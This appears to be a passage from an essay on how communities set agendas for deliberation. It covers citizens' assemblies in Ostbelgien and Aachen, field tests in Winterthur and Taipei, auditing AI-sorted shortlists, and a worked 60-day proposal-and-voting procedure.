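The German-speaking region of East Belgium has used one part of the idea since 2019. It has a permanent Citizens' Council of 24 people, drawn by lot from former members of citizens' assemblies. In *Agenda-setting and Monitoring Citizens' Assemblies*, Gebauer, Sautter and colleagues write that the Council collects suggestions and words the question for each new assembly. The first call for topics brought nearly 30 proposals from citizens, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Ostbelgien Model*, so the Council did not have an overwhelming number to consider.

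Citizens in Ostbelgien at first needed 100 signatures to propose a topic. *The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the region dropped this rule because proposals rarely met it. However, at least one topic must now come from the body that sets parliament's own agenda. Politicians reasonably wanted advice on matters they were about to decide, but Velghe and colleagues say that parliament's influence over the agenda needs watching.

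The Council can decide what an assembly discusses but not how parliament responds to its recommendations. Gebauer and colleagues found that politicians fully supported only 2 of the first assembly's 13 recommendations and 6 of the second's 31. Several of the fully supported recommendations matched reforms already under way. Politicians accepted others in forms that sometimes contradicted their original purpose. However, Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) reports that one assembly proposed a partial ban on smartphones in schools, a later group argued for a total ban, and the total ban took effect in 2025.

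The German city of Aachen lets all residents choose the topic of its citizens' assembly in an online survey, but others prepare the list of topics. According to *Permanent citizens' assembly in Aachen*, an account by the website buergerrat.de, a supporting body first discusses the proposals, and a resident's proposal needs at least 125 signatures.

### Field tests in Winterthur and Taipei

In *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, Yang and Bachmann (2025) tested ways to combine votes with discussion, including one at Kultur Komitee, a citizens' committee that awards cultural grants in the Swiss city of Winterthur. The organisers invited 300 people at random, and 37 accepted. They cut 134 applications to 56 and had the members vote online for any they approved.

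The committee then used the Method of Equal Shares for half of the money, 190,000 francs. Each member gets an equal share, about 5,000 francs in this case, which can go only to projects that member approved. A project is funded if its supporters have enough money left to split the cost. Six members could therefore fund the largest grant, 30,000 francs, even if nobody else wanted it. Eighteen projects were selected, and the money was spread slightly more evenly than if the committee had funded the most popular projects.

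Members allocated the other half by discussion, first in groups of members who had voted alike and then in mixed groups. They chose 17 projects, seven of which would also have won on votes alone. Of the other ten, seven were chosen mainly because of the like-minded groups and three mainly because of the mixed groups. Letting like-minded members talk first may therefore bring up options that a vote would miss, though one committee is not enough to be sure.

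Members could move a slider to see what the algorithm would fund with more or less money. They settled on half, which was the organisers' default setting and may have influenced their choice. Seventy-eight applications were already out of consideration before the members voted, and a fair rule for dividing money can't restore them to the vote.

In Taipei, vTaiwan used votes to set the agenda for a meeting about AI regulation. In December 2024, 104 people voted online on statements through Polis, and 44 people then came to a workshop. They discussed the five statements that had most divided the online voters, and voted on each before and after discussing it. Choosing topics by disagreement prevents an organiser from filling a meeting with points that everyone accepts.

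Fifty-three percent of participants changed their answer on whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, and opinions on that question became less spread out. Thirty percent changed their answer on whether to leave AI's effects on industry to the market. Some participants objected to the wording of the statements, which they couldn't change. Yang and Bachmann warn that the live display of votes may have swayed people, and recommend some secret voting when the stakes are high. Participants were self-selected, so the shifts may not represent the wider public.

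### Checking an AI-written shortlist

A community that uses AI to sort proposals needs extra checks, such as using several models from different developers. If each of three models misses an option 20% of the time and their errors are independent, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time. The community gets this benefit only if it keeps every option that any model finds. If it keeps only those that at least two models find, it loses an option about 10% of the time. Models share many errors, so the real gain will be smaller, and people still need to read some of the proposals themselves.

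The forum should also publish the models' versions and instructions, so that members can rerun the models with a sentence of the instructions changed or removed. Researchers used this method to trace the political lean of X's background notes to a single guideline.

Each option on the shortlist should link to the comments behind it. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) describes an imaginary healthcare consultation in which Spanish-speaking participants worry about undocumented residents' access to care. The AI summary puts their comments under "access and affordability" and leaves out the specific concern. Weinberg recommends showing people how the system classified what they wrote and letting them report mistakes. On the forum, the person who proposed "Switch the tool off" would learn that a model had filed it under "Limit the tool's powers"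 and could take it out. Hardly any Habermolt users corrected their agents, so few people may check, and the forum shouldn't treat silence as consent.

Weinberg also wants independent tests of whether AI summaries preserve rare and dissenting views as well as human summaries do, and would bar any tool that fails. The article reports no trial of this proposal.

An auditor could test the forum's shortlist by regenerating it, say 20 times, with the comments in a different order, other models and slightly different instructions. If "Switch the tool off" appears in 11 of the 20 shortlists, its absence from the official one was partly luck, and it should go on the ballot. If it appears in none, the models may all have missed it. To check for such gaps, the auditor can have people read a random 100 of the 400 proposals. They would almost certainly see a view that appears in 20 of the 400, but would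 have about a 24% chance of missing one that appears in only five.

An explanation of how the group reached its decision may also make losing easier to accept. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 181 Americans voted on three proposals, such as a minimum wage of $30 an hour, and each time learned that the decision had gone against them. About half first saw a map that arranged other people by their predicted support for the proposal, and could listen to clips of those people describing their experiences. Participants who saw the map trusted the decisions more, by 0.71 standard deviations, and better understood how they were reached. Their views on the policies didn't change significantly.

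Some participants had also given a 45-minute interview to an AI system, which made them feel more heard, but the map increased their trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants had invested more in the process and so reacted worse to losing.

The researchers fixed the result of each decision in advance, without a real group, and chose which people to show so that the map matched it. A display can therefore increase trust in an outcome that somebody has arranged, so it is a poor safeguard unless members can also check the ballots and the shortlist.

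### A procedure for 1,000 members and 400 proposals

The forum could combine these remedies in a procedure that takes 60 days. The thresholds below are only examples.

1. Before anyone submits a proposal, a rules panel of 15 members chosen by lot publishes the dates, thresholds, counting rule and default. Nobody can change them until the vote is over.
2. On days 1 to 14, each member may submit one proposal, and 400 arrive.
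3. On days 15 to 18, three AI models look for duplicates. The forum merges two proposals only if all three models and both authors agree. Meanwhile, a different panel of 20 members reads everything and may add up to three missing options. If each proposal has 150 words and three readers, each panellist reads 60 proposals, which takes less than 40 minutes. Suppose 120 proposals remain.
4. On days 19 to 25, each member who takes part sees 20 proposals at random and marks those they could support. If 600 members do so, each proposal gets about 100 readers. It goes forward if at least 10% of them support it. Using a percentage means that a proposal doesn't suffer because few people have seen it.
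5. On days 26 to 32, members mark their support among all the remaining proposals, say 40. LiquidFeedback's proportional queue then fills six places on the ballot.
6. On days 33 to 39, any proposal that the forum left out, or a new one, can still get onto the ballot with 100 signatures. Each member may sign only one petition, so petitions can add at most ten options. Suppose two succeed.
7. On days 40 to 53, members discuss the eight options in random groups of about fifteen. Authors can revise their texts until day 46, and their supporters can withdraw.
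8. On days 54 to 60, members rank the eight options, the default and "none of these, reopen the question". Each ballot has its own random order, and votes stay sealed until the close. The forum counts them by ranked pairs, then publishes the ballots without names, along with the audit of the shortlist.

Suppose 15% of members want to switch the tool off, including 90 of the 600 who take part. If the models wrongly treat their proposal as a duplicate, its author can refuse the merger. In step 4, the proposal has about a 5.5% chance of being eliminated because of who happens to read it. In step 5, a group needs at least 86 members (more than 600/7) to be sure of a place, so these 90 will get one if they all support the same proposals. If they don't, they can try to collect 100 signatures from the roughly 150 members who want the tool off. A moderator who wanted to keep the option off the ballot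 would have to block it at several stages that different people control.

A member who reads 20 proposals in step 4, 40 in step 5 and the final ballot will spend about 45 minutes, not counting discussion. For 600 members that is 450 hours, so the forum should keep the procedure for important decisions that are hard to reverse. The forum could save members most of the reading in step 5 by estimating a representative order from incomplete ratings, a problem that *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) studies, but members would find the result harder to check.

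The signatures and ratings also depend on each person having only one account. The forum could admit only accounts that existed before it announced the question. That would stop someone from creating 100 accounts to pass a petition, but not someone who had created them a year earlier.

### The filter that remains

When everyone can make proposals, there are too many to consider, so the community has to filter them, and whoever designs the filter influences the agenda. The forum's procedure has at least four filters: merging duplicates, the 10% threshold, the six places and the 100 signatures. The rules panel chose all of them. A second panel could review its choices, but someone would have to set that panel's powers too.

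The forum can't escape this regress, but can make it less useful to anyone who wants a particular result. The rules panel works before it knows which proposals will arrive, so it often can't tell whom a threshold would help. This protection is weaker if everyone already knows what the dispute will be about. Members chosen by lot serve once, so they can't adjust the rules over several votes to suit themselves. Members can also overrule most of the filters by petition, so a biased shortlist is less likely to decide the result.

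A petition to add options is itself a filter, and the number of available signatures limits how open it can be. If each of 1,000 members may sign once, the number of options added times the signatures each one needs can't exceed 1,000. A threshold of 100 allows at most ten extra options but excludes one backed by 99 members. A threshold of 20 would admit that option along with as many as 49 others, and few members would read them all.
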